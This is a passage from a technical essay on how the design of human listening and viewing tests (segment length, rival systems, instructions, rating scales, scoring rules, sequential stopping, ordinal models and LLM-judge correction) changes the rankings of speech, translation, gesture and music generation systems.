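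Pandey, Edlund and colleagues (2023) studied much shorter stretches in *Listener sensitivity to deviating obstruents in WaveNet*. They played phrases of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 syllables to 128 Prolific participants, who judged whether each came from a human or a machine. The synthetic phrases came from two systems that used WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave. Pandey and colleagues report that length had no reliable effect on accuracy overall.

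The overall result hides a difference between human and synthetic speech. In randomly chosen phrases, accuracy for human speech rose by 23 percentage points between the shortest and longest phrases, while accuracy for synthetic speech stayed level or fell slightly. Longer phrases seem to have made listeners more likely to answer "human", which is correct for recordings and wrong for synthetic speech. The exception was synthetic phrases rich in obstruents, consonants such as *p*, *t* and *s* that block or restrict the flow of air. Accuracy for these phrases rose by 32 points with length, because WaveNet reproduces some obstruents poorly and longer phrases gave listeners more of them to hear.

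The results for the longest phrases are also fragile, because each participant heard only four phrases of 32 syllables, two of them synthetic. At a normal speaking rate, 32 syllables last around seven seconds, which is about the length of the shortest gesture segments, so the experiment provides no evidence about paragraphs.

### Whole documents in translation

The best-known case for longer segments comes from the dispute over whether Microsoft's Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between the system's translation and a human one. The translators judged some texts one sentence at a time and others as whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that conveyed its meaning better. Another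 saw only the English and chose the better text.

| Question | Segment | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Meaning | Document | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English | Document | 99 | 44 | 69% |

When raters judged meaning, they favored the machine on sentences and the human translator on documents. Only the human translator's lead was statistically significant, so the machine's lead on sentences could be due to chance.

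A direct test of the change between sentences and documents gives p = 0.013 for meaning and p = 0.16 for the quality of the English. These values assume that all judgments are independent, which they are not, because four translators judged the same documents. If the true standard error were 27% larger, the change for meaning would not be significant either. The result for meaning is reasonable evidence that raters favoured the human translator more when they judged documents, but it is weaker than its later influence might suggest.

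A plausible reason for the change is that some translation errors are noticeable only across sentences. In one of the articles, the human translator consistently called a new app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might pass in a sentence by itself, but a reader of the whole article could think they referred to different apps.

Document judging has since become normal at WMT. Kocmi and colleagues report that the source texts in 2025 were whole documents of several paragraphs. For most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they see the document, mark the errors in each passage and then score that passage from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) planned to use the contrastive version of ESA in 2026. When Zouhar and colleagues tested this version, annotators saw documents of up to four paragraphs but still scored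 each paragraph separately.

Scoring each passage is different from judging the document as a whole. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters who see a document take its consistency into account. They used 23 English documents with Korean translations by nine machine systems and a human. Ten professional translators scored the passages in isolation, in a normal document, and in a document that mixed passages from different systems, for a total of 18,420 judgments.

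The average scores were 85.6 for isolated passages, 86.1 for normal documents and 86.9 for mixed ones. In an equivalence test with a margin of three points, no two settings differed meaningfully. The translators did not mark more errors in the mixed documents either. Yet three raters who saw matched passages from a normal and a mixed document correctly identified the single translator's work in 87% of trials. People can recognise inconsistency, but they had no clear way to record it in passage scores. This may be why Läubli and colleagues, who asked for one choice per document, found that the longer segment had an effect.

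Rankings can change even when the overall averages are equivalent, because some systems can rise while others fall. In the published averages, 41 of the 45 pairs kept their order between isolated passages and normal documents. Three of the four reversals were between systems with similar scores, and the fourth involved a larger difference.

| System | Isolated passages | Normal documents | Mixed documents |
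|---|---|---|---|
| GemTrans | 86.4 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IRB-MT | 81.5 | 85.1 | 82.2 |

GemTrans led IRB-MT by 5 points on isolated passages but trailed it by 2.3 points in normal documents. Kim and colleagues placed the two systems in different significance clusters both times, but the order reversed. If the reversal is real, GemTrans translates individual passages well but doesn't keep them consistent with each other, and its score recovers in mixed documents because it no longer causes the inconsistency between passages.

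Chance could plausibly explain this result. This pair is the most extreme of 45, and two literary texts account for 45% of all judgments. In the document setting, the same two annotators scored every passage of a system's translation of a text. If one of them scored one of those literary texts ten points too low, the system's overall average would fall by about a point. Scoring passages in isolation can spread such differences over more annotators. A new study of these two systems with more documents could settle whether the result is due to chance, at modest cost.

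Annotators spent 61 seconds on each passage in a normal document and 76 seconds on each isolated passage, probably because the document saved them from working out the context every time. In 20 hours, they could therefore make about 1,180 judgments in documents or 950 in isolation. The extra judgments add less information than their number suggests, because those from the same document share a topic and an annotator. Still, long segments reduce precision mainly when annotators give only one judgment per segment. Scoring every passage avoids most of that loss, but the scores may miss the qualities that justified showing the document.

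### Short clips and full tracks of music

Early studies of generated music used very short clips. In *Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition*, Thickstun, Harchaoui and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people whether clips came from a human composer or their model. They measured length in frames, the moments at which any instrument's note changes. Clips ranged from 10 frames (2 to 4 seconds) to 50 frames (10 to 20 seconds).

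| Frames in the clip | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53% | 57% | 66% | 67% | 68% |

Listeners' accuracy at telling the model from a composer rose from 53% to 68% with longer clips. With 200 answers at each length, that rise is about three standard errors, but the differences between the three longest lengths are well within chance. The model chose each note using only the previous ten frames, so a ten-frame clip can't reveal that it forgets what came earlier, and listeners did little better than guessing on clips of that length. Thickstun and colleagues tested listeners on only one model, so this is again a change in the size of a gap and not in a ranking. But a rival model with a much longer memory would have had almost no room to do better on ten-frame clips.

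Listening tests still used short clips when systems began to generate music from text descriptions. Google's 2023 test of MusicLM, one of the first such systems, used ten-second clips. Today's arenas use tracks closer in length to a finished song. Artificial Analysis generates tracks of about three minutes for its music leaderboards, or the nearest length a model supports.

However, evaluators can vote after hearing only ten seconds of each track. The company says it set this minimum so that votes reflect the overall output rather than a first impression, but ten seconds is less than 6% of a three-minute track. If most evaluators stop early, the leaderboard mostly ranks openings, and a model whose songs get much worse in the second minute is barely penalized. If they listen to the end, their votes also reflect structure, but each vote takes over six minutes, so 20 hours yields only about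 200 votes.

An arena could learn more by recording how long each evaluator listened and ranking the models separately from short and long listens. But people stop early when one track is obviously bad, so those pairs would end up among the short listens and make the differences between models look larger there than they are. Assigning the listening time at random would avoid this problem.

A model with a fixed output length of 30 seconds can compete with one that produces three minutes. The shorter output leaves less time for mistakes, but raters might also mark it down for being short. Both effects can influence the same leaderboard, and the votes alone don't separate them.

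### Testing whether length changes the order

A direct test would cut short and long segments from the same outputs, assign raters to a length at random and ask both groups the same question. The short segments should come from the beginning, middle and end of the long ones. If they all came from the beginning, a system whose outputs start well and get worse would get lower ratings on the long segments, and this would look like an effect of length when it was caused by the position of the clips.

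Such a test needs many judgments. Suppose 53% of raters truly prefer B at ten seconds and 47% at 40 seconds. To detect this change of six points with 80% power, the developer needs

2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 1,090

independent judgments at each length. With the timings used earlier, that takes about 33 hours.

Detecting a change doesn't establish a reversal, since the preference might have fallen only from 56% to 50%. A reversal requires significant leads for both B at ten seconds and A at 40 seconds. Collecting about 2,180 judgments per length, which takes 67 hours, gives an 80% chance of detecting each lead but only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising the chance of detecting both to 80% takes about 87 hours, more than four times the original budget.

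With ten systems, the developer would have to check 45 pairs for reversals and correct for multiple comparisons. Testing only one pair, chosen because of a prediction made in advance, needs fewer ratings. For example, the developer might predict that a model with a ten-second memory will fall behind one with a longer memory.

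## How the question, the rival systems and the response scale change the order

A developer's choice of segment length can change how systems rank even when their outputs stay the same. So can the choice of what to ask, which systems to test together, whom to recruit and how raters record their answers.

### Attractive motion and fit to speech

Gesture researchers usually want to know whether motion looks natural and whether it fits the speech. Most use the same set-up for both and change only the question, and raters then tend to judge that better-looking motion fits the speech better. This happened in the 2020 gesture contest even though raters had instructions to ignore how human-like the motion looked. Kucherenko and colleagues reanalysed the contest's ratings segment by segment and found a correlation of 0.51 between human-likeness and fit.

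The mismatching tests in later contests avoid most of this problem because they compare a system's motion for one passage of speech only with the same system's motion for another. If a system ignores the speech, raters should pick the matched video about half the time, however attractive the motion is.

One of the two clips can still happen to look better. In the 2022 contest, the correlation between how human-like a clip looked and how often raters picked it was 0.26 for full-body motion and 0.32 for upper-body motion. But every clip appeared both with its own speech and with other speech, so its appearance helped the matched side as often as the mismatched side. The remaining effect is mostly noise, which pulls a system's score towards 50%.

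For BEAT2, Nagy and colleagues removed even this difference by showing the same motion in both videos, once with its own speech and once with speech from another segment in the same voice. The 311 raters chose the video in which the movements fit the speech better. The alignment score is the share of votes for the matched video, with clear preferences counted double and ties split between the two videos.

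| Condition | Place in realism | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1 | about 74% |
| ConvoFusion | 2 | near 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | 3 | near 50% |
| HoloGest | 4 | about 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 5 | about 57% |
| AMUSE | 6 | near 50% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 7 | about 60% |

DiffuseStyleGesture came last in realism but shared first place among the models in alignment, where the two most realistic models did no better than chance. With roughly 1,100 votes per condition, the difference between two alignment scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if votes are independent. The 10-point gap between DiffuseStyleGesture and ConvoFusion is therefore very unlikely to be sampling error, but the 3-point gap between DiffuseStyleGesture and Semantic Gesticulator could be.

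These results cast doubt on earlier claims. Five of the six models' own papers had reported alignment close to or better than that of human motion, and none of the 26 papers in the survey by Nagy and colleagues used a mismatching test. In HoloGest's original study, raters gave HoloGest 4.47 out of 5 for fit and DiffuseStyleGesture 3.91. The two models were level once appearance could no longer affect the result, although the change of dataset may also have helped close the gap.

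Speech can distort judgments of motion too. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people videos of gestures with the sound on and told them to ignore the speech and rate how human-like the motion looked. The raters still gave real human motion lower scores when it accompanied the wrong speech. Muting the videos prevents this. The gap between human and synthetic motion also depended on which of seven avatars a participant saw. It was 2.65 standard deviations on a photorealistic avatar and 0.88 on a stick figure.

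Raters asked to score two qualities separately may still give them nearly the same scores. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one group rate silent clips and another rate the same clips with sound. Of the four models tested, SemTalk generally came second without sound and EMAGE came second with it. The group with sound rated timing and match to the content separately, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.974 across 60 generated clips. The same people answered both questions about each clip, so one general impression may have shaped both answers.

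### What a mismatching test misses

A system can score near 50% even when its motion fits the speech. Gentle rhythmic movement can suit many different sentences, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose motion suited any speech would score near chance. A system that hardly moves would also score near chance, because its matched and mismatched videos look alike.

When Nagy and colleagues asked raters for their reasons, the raters mentioned rhythm and timing far more often than meaning or emotion, so a high score does not show that gestures convey meaning. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) suggests that researchers could adapt the method to narrower questions, for instance by using only segments with meaningful gestures.

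Mismatching also reduces statistical power. In the 2022 study of upper-body motion, 53 of 55 pairs differed significantly in human-likeness but only 10 in fit, and all 10 involved human motion. Direct ratings of fit had separated 29 of 36 pairs in 2020, but some of those differences probably reflected how the motion looked rather than how well it fit. However, a mismatching score depends much less on which other systems are in the study, because raters never compare one system with another.

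### Rival systems and the range of quality

Ordinary ratings depend heavily on which rival systems are in the test. Raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale even when all the outputs are good, which is called range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They took an existing test of 187 sources of speech, including some human recordings, and ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. The table covers the top 11, which form 55 pairs. Its last column compares their order in each new test with their order in the full test.

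| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 |

Sample size does not explain the rise from 2 significant pairs to 25. Increasing the ratings from 304 to 384 reduces standard errors by only 11%, and the test with 93 systems produced 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings as the full test.

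The Bonferroni correction may explain part of it, though Cooper and Yamagishi do not state how many tests they corrected for. If they corrected for every pair in each test, a difference between two systems had to reach 4.7 standard errors to be significant among 187 systems, but only 3.3 among 11. The smallest test also had just 24 listeners, who each rated every system 16 times, whereas in the full test each listener rated each system once. The analysis treated these repeated ratings as independent, so 25 is probably too high.

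The scores are more direct evidence of the bias. No clip from the top 11 systems received a 1 in the full test, but many did when listeners heard only those 11. One system's average fell by 1.28 points. Some decline was likely anyway, because Cooper and Yamagishi chose the systems for their high scores, and some of those scores were high partly by chance. But with about 300 ratings per system, chance would explain a drop of perhaps a tenth of a point.

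The range probably also changed the order somewhat, but 11 systems and 24 listeners are too few to be sure. The rank correlation fell to 0.31 in the smallest test. Chance in the original ranking can't easily explain this, since the test with 93 systems had agreed with that ranking well. However, the two pairs that differed significantly in the full test kept their order throughout.

A very poor baseline can therefore help a weak result reach significance under the BH procedure, but it can also squeeze the good systems into a narrow part of the scale and hide the differences between them. Adding very good new systems can likewise squeeze the older ones together. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a repeat of part of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge in which three of the original systems scored a full point lower when rated alongside four modern ones. The three stayed in the same order, but one difference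 between them was no longer significant.

### Instructions and raters

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, varied the raters and instructions but always used the same 200 clips, 50 from each of three synthesisers and a human reader. Nine people rated each clip from 1 to 5. The table shows some of their results.

| Raters and instructions | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
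|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no screening | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Prolific, naturalness, brief instructions | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Prolific, naturalness, each score explained | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Prolific, distortion only | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Prolific, naturalness, list of factors to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

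Chiang and colleagues count at least three different rankings of the synthesisers, but some of the reversals are tiny. VITS comes last in the bottom row by 0.01 points, and Tacotron 2's lead over VITS when each score is explained is only about 1.2 standard errors. Each Prolific test also had just nine raters, so the published intervals understate the true uncertainty. Asking about distortion had a much clearer effect, turning VITS's deficit of 0.09 points against Tacotron 2 into a lead of 0.78.

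Raters' location changed the gaps between systems more than their order. Mechanical Turk workers in Britain rated the human reader 0.54 points above VITS, while workers in India put the gap at only 0.05. Neither group rated FastSpeech2 above Tacotron 2, nor did workers in the United States. A rater's accent can also affect scores. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, listeners gave higher scores for voice and accent similarity when they shared the speaker's accent.

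Even one word in the instructions may change ratings. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality, found that one group of listeners rated the same muffled sound much lower when it served as an anchor. Their training had used the word "anchors", which may have led them to expect a bad sound.

Readers often cannot check for such effects. Chiang and colleagues surveyed 80 speech synthesis papers from Interspeech 2022 and found that 62 did not name the recruitment platform, 68 did not explain how they screened raters and 51 left out the instructions.

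### Less noise or a different measurement

A design change can reduce the noise in a measurement or change what is being measured. If a share q of raters answer at random, every expected gap between systems shrinks to 1 − q times its original size, but no gap changes direction. When half the raters guess, a true preference of 60% shows up as 55%, and detecting it takes 785 judgments instead of 196. Removing the guessers should widen the gaps without changing the expected order.

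The listening test on Mechanical Turk fits this pattern fairly well. Chiang and colleagues played 90 experienced workers ten pairs of clips, each with a human recording and a synthetic one, and kept the 29 workers who judged the human recording more natural in over 70% of the pairs. The gap between the human reader and FastSpeech2 was 0.16 points without screening and 0.99 with it. Screening also moved FastSpeech2 from slightly ahead of Tacotron 2 to clearly behind it, but the original lead could easily have been due to chance.

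Screening of this kind can introduce bias. It selected people who prefer human recordings, so their ratings aren't a fair test of whether VITS sounds as natural as a human. This is much less of a problem for comparisons between synthesisers.

By contrast, the question about distortion changed what raters judged. VITS did much better, while FastSpeech2 and Tacotron 2 did about the same. Less random answering would not produce that pattern. A developer who cares about clean audio can use the result, but it doesn't show that VITS has the most natural intonation.

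*Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. The researchers asked Scottish listeners which of two clips was closer in accent to a recording of a woman from Edinburgh. One clip was a real recording of a man with a similar accent, which a program had converted to a compact form and back. The other was an imitation of the same man by XTTS, a synthesiser that makes noticeable accent errors. The researchers expected listeners to choose the real recording.

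In the plain version of the test, 15 listeners showed no significant preference for the real recording. The preference became significant when Zhong and colleagues added a transcript and rejected listeners who could not identify the reference accent as Scottish. When listeners also had to highlight the words or sounds that differed, 64% of choices favoured the real recording, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 71%. On average, five accepted listeners were then enough for significance in a one-sided test, while a two-sided test would need about six. Highlighting also raised the typical duration from about 18 minutes to 31.

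The change looks like a gain in sensitivity because the researchers had good reason to expect a particular answer. But a transcript draws attention to individual sounds, and listeners can't easily highlight intonation on it, so a synthesiser with accurate vowels and the wrong intonation might do better in the new test than in ordinary listening. Screening also narrowed the claim to listeners who can recognise a Scottish accent.

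### Sliders, scores and choices

When systems differ widely, the response format may hardly affect their order. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared single ratings, standard MUSHRA and a variant of it on three versions of a speech codec. All three formats gave the same order, though single ratings separated the versions slightly less.

However, sliders do not remove range-equalising bias. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) recommends pairwise choices to avoid this bias, since they give raters no scale to spread their scores across. Nagy and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons partly because earlier research had found that raters agree with each other more when they compare than when they score.

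Long questionnaires seem to do worse than direct ratings. Werner, Beskow and Deichler (2024), in *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality*, describe an earlier comparison in which a 15-question form took longer, produced less agreement between raters and missed subtle differences. In their own study, 30 people rated gestures both on a screen and in virtual reality. The average score was 3.11 on the screen and 3.24 in virtual reality, but the three gesture models ranked in the same order in both.

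The scoring rule can change the ranking even when the votes are the same. In the 2022 gesture contest, raters could choose the matched video, the mismatched one or a tie. The table shows the votes for three of the ten synthetic systems in the upper-body study, scored in three ways.

| System | Matched | Tie | Mismatched | Ties split equally | Ties dropped | Matched votes as a share of all votes |
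|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USQ | 504 | 182 | 310 | 59.7% | 61.9% | 50.6% |
| USM | 503 | 175 | 328 | 58.7% | 60.5% | 50.0% |
| USL | 282 | 548 | 159 | 56.2% | 63.9% | 28.5% |

USL ranks third of the ten if ties count half for each side, first if the analyst drops them, and last if only outright choices of the matched video count. Its motion had the lowest human-likeness rating in the study, and Kucherenko and colleagues suspect that raters chose ties so often because USL produced so little movement. Dropping ties limits the ranking to comparisons in which raters saw a difference, which excludes 55% of USL's comparisons.

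How a study scores strong preferences can also change the order of the systems. *Fake it to make it* (2024), which tests systems that generate speech and gesture together, scores each answer from −2 to 2 and averages the scores. The BEAT2 rule instead counts a clear preference as two votes and calculates a percentage. Suppose 100 people judge each of two systems. For system X, 45 clearly prefer the matched video, 20 clearly prefer the mismatched one and 35 see no difference. For system Y, 70 slightly prefer the matched video and 30 slightly prefer the mismatched one.

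X's average is (45 × 2 − 20 × 2)/100 = 0.50, and Y's is 0.40, so X wins. Under the BEAT2 rule, X gets 107.5 of 165 votes, or 65%, and Y gets 70%, so Y wins. The average rewards strong preferences, whereas the percentage measures how one-sided the votes are. If all of Y's votes were clear instead of slight, its average would double, but its percentage would still be 70%.

### Why a larger sample doesn't remove bias

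Suppose system A's gestures fit the speech slightly better than B's, so that 53% of raters would choose A if they judged only fit. But B's motion looks better, which lowers A's share to 47%. With 100 independent votes, the study has about a 9% chance of declaring B significantly better at fitting the speech. That chance rises to 47% with 1,000 votes and almost 100% with 10,000.

More votes bring the estimate closer to 47%, but the developer wanted to estimate the 53%. With 100 votes, the bias is 6 percentage points and the standard error is 5, so the typical error is √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 points. With 10,000 votes it is still 6.0 points. The confidence interval shrinks tenfold, so readers can no longer tell from it that the answer might be wrong. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help either, because it protects against chance differences, and the preference for B's looks is real.

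### Choosing a design after seeing the results

A developer who tries several designs and reports the one in which her system wins is running multiple comparisons, even if her paper reports only one test. If the systems are equal, each design has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant win for hers. With ten designs and new raters each time, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%.

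A researcher can also search for a significant result without collecting new data. Three ways of handling ties, two ways of weighting strong preferences and two rules for excluding raters make 12 possible analyses of the same votes. Their results will be similar, so the risk of a false positive grows more slowly than with new raters, but a lead near the threshold can easily be significant in one analysis and not in another.

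A researcher who records every design and analysis she tried can treat them as one family when correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhong and colleagues published all six versions of their accent test, and the best result remains significant after such a correction. Its 64% preference is about 4.5 standard errors from an even split, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005, or 0.003 after Bonferroni correction for six designs.

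Multiple-comparison correction cannot resolve ranking differences between designs that measure different things. DiffuseStyleGesture's developers could truthfully report that their model tied for first among the BEAT2 models in alignment, and ConvoFusion's developers could report that theirs came first in realism. Neither result is a false positive, so no significance threshold would remove it. Readers need to know that the benchmark measured both alignment and realism.

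A developer can still improve her study design before the main study, as long as she doesn't use her own system's results to choose it. She can test different instructions, screening rules and scales on other systems whose order she already knows, as Zhong and colleagues did with a real recording and a flawed imitation. She then writes down the final design and scoring rule before collecting new judgments of her own system.

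## Getting more precision from a fixed budget

Once a developer has decided what raters will see and be asked, she can still get more precision from each judgment through closer pairing, more detailed answers, a better statistical model, smarter allocation of judgments and cheap automated scores. Each method relies on an assumption, and some produce false differences when that assumption fails.

### Pairing

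If the scores of two systems have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the difference between paired scores has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² for unrelated scores. A paired comparison therefore needs only 1 − r times as many scores as an unpaired one. In the invented study of systems A and B, the sentence averages had a correlation of 0.65, so pairing cut the requirement by almost two thirds.

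Single ratings of two systems usually correlate less than averages of 20 ratings do, because single ratings contain a lot of error that the systems don't share. Pairing single ratings therefore improves precision less than pairing averages does.

Pairing can also force the analyst to discard data, which is why Kucherenko and colleagues chose an unpaired test of human-likeness in 2023. Their 200 raters each completed ten pages of eight videos. One source of motion received 2,000 ratings, so it must have appeared on every page. The other 14 sources shared the remaining seven places on each page and got about 1,000 ratings each, but any two of them appeared together on only about 460 pages. A paired test on 460 pairs is more precise than an unpaired test on 1,000 ratings per system only if 1 − r is below 0.46, so the correlation r must be above 0.54.

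The contest may not have gotten this benefit, because Kucherenko and colleagues also write that they included only pages with valid ratings in both conditions. If so, the unpaired test used the same 460 pages a paired test would have, and dropping the pairing gained nothing. The sentence may be left over from earlier contests.

A third analysis would have avoided the choice. Each rater scored every synthetic system about five times, so an analyst could subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and then use all the ratings, whether or not two systems shared a page. A mixed model does both in one step.

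Pairing mattered less in the study of fit to speech. Kucherenko and colleagues had reanalysed older data of the same kind with paired and unpaired t-tests and found no noteworthy difference. A likely reason is that each rater compared two videos in every answer, so the rater's strictness had cancelled out before the test.

### Graded responses

Kucherenko and colleagues moved from three response options to five because their confidence intervals had been wide. If raters' preferences follow a normal curve and the options divide it in the best places, a forced choice keeps 64% of the information about a small average preference, three options keep 81% and five keep 92%. Under these assumptions, going from three options to five improves precision as much as collecting about 14% more judgments, and going from a forced choice to five improves it as much as collecting about 44% more.

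Real raters may not use the options so efficiently. In the 2023 speech study, the best entry scored 0.39 ± 0.07 on the scale from −2 to 2, about 11 standard errors above chance. If preference strength is ignored and ties are split evenly, 62% of answers favour the matched video. With about 1,800 responses, that is at least 10 standard errors above 50%, and more after accounting for ties, so recording preference strength added little for this system. The larger sample probably improved precision more, since going from about 1,000 to 1,800 responses per system narrows an interval by a quarter.

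Graded answers also give more weight to people who habitually choose the extremes, which is another reason to fix the scoring rule in advance.

### Ordinal mixed-effects models

A better analysis costs nothing in rater time. Howcroft and Rieser recommend ordinal mixed-effects models, which assume that each rater has a continuous impression of quality and reports the category it falls into. For a five-point scale, the model estimates four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, that separate the categories. The probability of a rating of k or lower is

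P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ_k − q)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The quality q is the sum of an effect for the system, adjustments for the rater and the item, and further adjustments for how that rater and that item respond to that system. The last two correspond to the rater×system and item×system variation described earlier.

Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Two systems with qualities of 0 and 0.3 get average ratings of 3.00 and 3.29. Two better systems with qualities of 1.5 and 1.8 get 4.32 and 4.51. The true gap is 0.3 in both cases, but the gap in average ratings is a third smaller for the better pair because many of their ratings are already 5. An ordinal model corrects for this, which is useful when all the systems in a study are good.

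In Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, the ordinal model showed a roughly twofold gain over the usual linear model, which treats the categories as evenly spaced numbers. Some of this gain may come from how they calculated p-values. Their method for the linear model allowed for the small number of raters, but for the ordinal model they used the software's own p-values, which rely on a normal approximation. In their smallest design, which had 12 raters, an estimated effect may therefore have had to be about 2.2 standard errors from zero to be significant in the linear model, but only about 1.96 in the ordinal model. They simulated no comparisons between equal systems, so the results don't show how often each model produces false positives.

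An ordinal model can also go wrong when its assumptions fail, such as the usual assumption that every system's quality varies by the same amount. Suppose two systems both have an average quality of 1.0, but the quality of the second, erratic system varies twice as much. With the thresholds above, the steady system's ratings average 3.93 and the erratic one's average 3.67, because the scale has more room for the erratic system's failures than for its successes. Given enough ratings, both a linear model and the usual ordinal model will produce a significantly lower average estimate for the erratic system. An ordinal model that estimates a separate spread for each system can avoid this error. Leaving out the rater×system adjustment causes a separate problem of overconfidence, because the model then treats one person's ratings as independent.

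It makes sense to choose one model for the main analysis beforehand and run the other as a check. If only one model shows a difference, the result depends on assumptions about the scale. Clearer instructions may be a safer way to gain power than either model. In one of Howcroft and Rieser's datasets, new raters scored texts that other people had already rated, and the more detailed instructions produced higher agreement.

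### Sending judgments to the close pairs

Collecting 400 votes on each of the 28 pairs of eight systems takes 11,200 votes. Suppose two of the systems are so poor that 100 votes are enough to decide each of the 13 pairs that include them. Stopping those pairs at 100 frees 3,900 votes, which raises the other 15 pairs from 400 votes each to 660. For a single uncorrected test, the smallest detectable preference in those 15 pairs falls from 57.0% to 55.4%.

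Nagy and colleagues reduced the number of votes needed for BEAT2 in a similar way. According to GENEA Workshop's *About the Leaderboard*, Elo-type ratings suit such uneven data and let researchers evaluate each new system separately as it arrives.

Nagy and colleagues do not state exactly when they considered a pair settled. This hardly matters for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture, which both trail the other systems by more than 200 points. But two closely matched systems can look clearly different early on by chance, and an informal stopping rule would then end the comparison with the wrong result.

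### Checking the results early

The usual 5% false positive rate applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance. If the developer tests after every batch of votes and stops as soon as p is 0.05 or less, two equal systems have several chances to appear significantly different. The table shows how the risk of a false positive grows over five equally spaced checks. Its last column gives the stricter thresholds that the O'Brien-Fleming method, a common group-sequential test, uses to keep the total risk at 5%.

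| Check | Share of the planned votes | Chance of a false positive so far, stopping at p ≤ 0.05 | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 0.041 |

The risk of a false positive is 19% with ten significance checks and 37% with 100. A developer who keeps collecting votes until she gets a significant result will eventually get one, even if the systems are identical.

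The O'Brien-Fleming method only slightly raises the maximum number of votes because it reserves most of the 5% false-positive rate for the final test. To detect a 55% preference with 80% power, a study with five checks needs at most about 807 votes, compared with 785 for a single test at the end. If the preference really is 55%, the study often stops early and uses about 640 votes on average.

A group-sequential test requires a planned number of checks. A leaderboard that updates continuously needs an always-valid test, which allows a check after every vote. For a preference test without ties, one version calculates

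W = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, w)]

where n is the number of votes so far, w is the number for system B, and C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w votes from n. If raters have no preference, W behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the developer can stop whenever it does. For 28 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, she would wait until W reaches 28 × 20 = 560.

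This freedom reduces power. After 100 votes, B needs 66 wins to reach 20, compared with 61 in a single planned test. After 1,000 votes, it needs 556 instead of 532.

Both methods, in the forms given here, assume independent votes. If each rater casts 25 votes, the developer should check the results only after raters complete their sessions and use a test that treats the rater as the unit. Early stopping also exaggerates differences. If a study stops at 100 votes because B has 66 wins, its estimate is 66%, even if the true preference is 60%. The stopping rule limits false positives but doesn't correct this exaggeration, so readers need to know when and why the study stopped.

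### Correcting an automated judge with human ratings

A language model can score thousands of outputs for the price of a few human ratings, but its scores may favour one system. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human ratings to correct for this. In its simplest form, the estimate for a system is

human average + (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average over the outputs that people rated)

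Suppose an automated judge scores 1,000 outputs and averages 4.20. People rate 100 of them and average 3.80, while the judge averages 4.10 on the same 100. The corrected estimate is 3.80 + (4.20 − 4.10) = 3.90. The judge scores the shared outputs 0.30 points too high, but its lower average on them still indicates that they were slightly worse than the rest. A refinement multiplies the difference in parentheses by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the judge's scores are unrelated to human ratings.

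The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for the same outputs. With n human-rated outputs among N in total, the human ratings are worth about

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

ratings without a judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a software package that applies such corrections to nine common tests. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the human ratings worth roughly 1.5 times as many, and 0.6 made them worth 2.3 times as many. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

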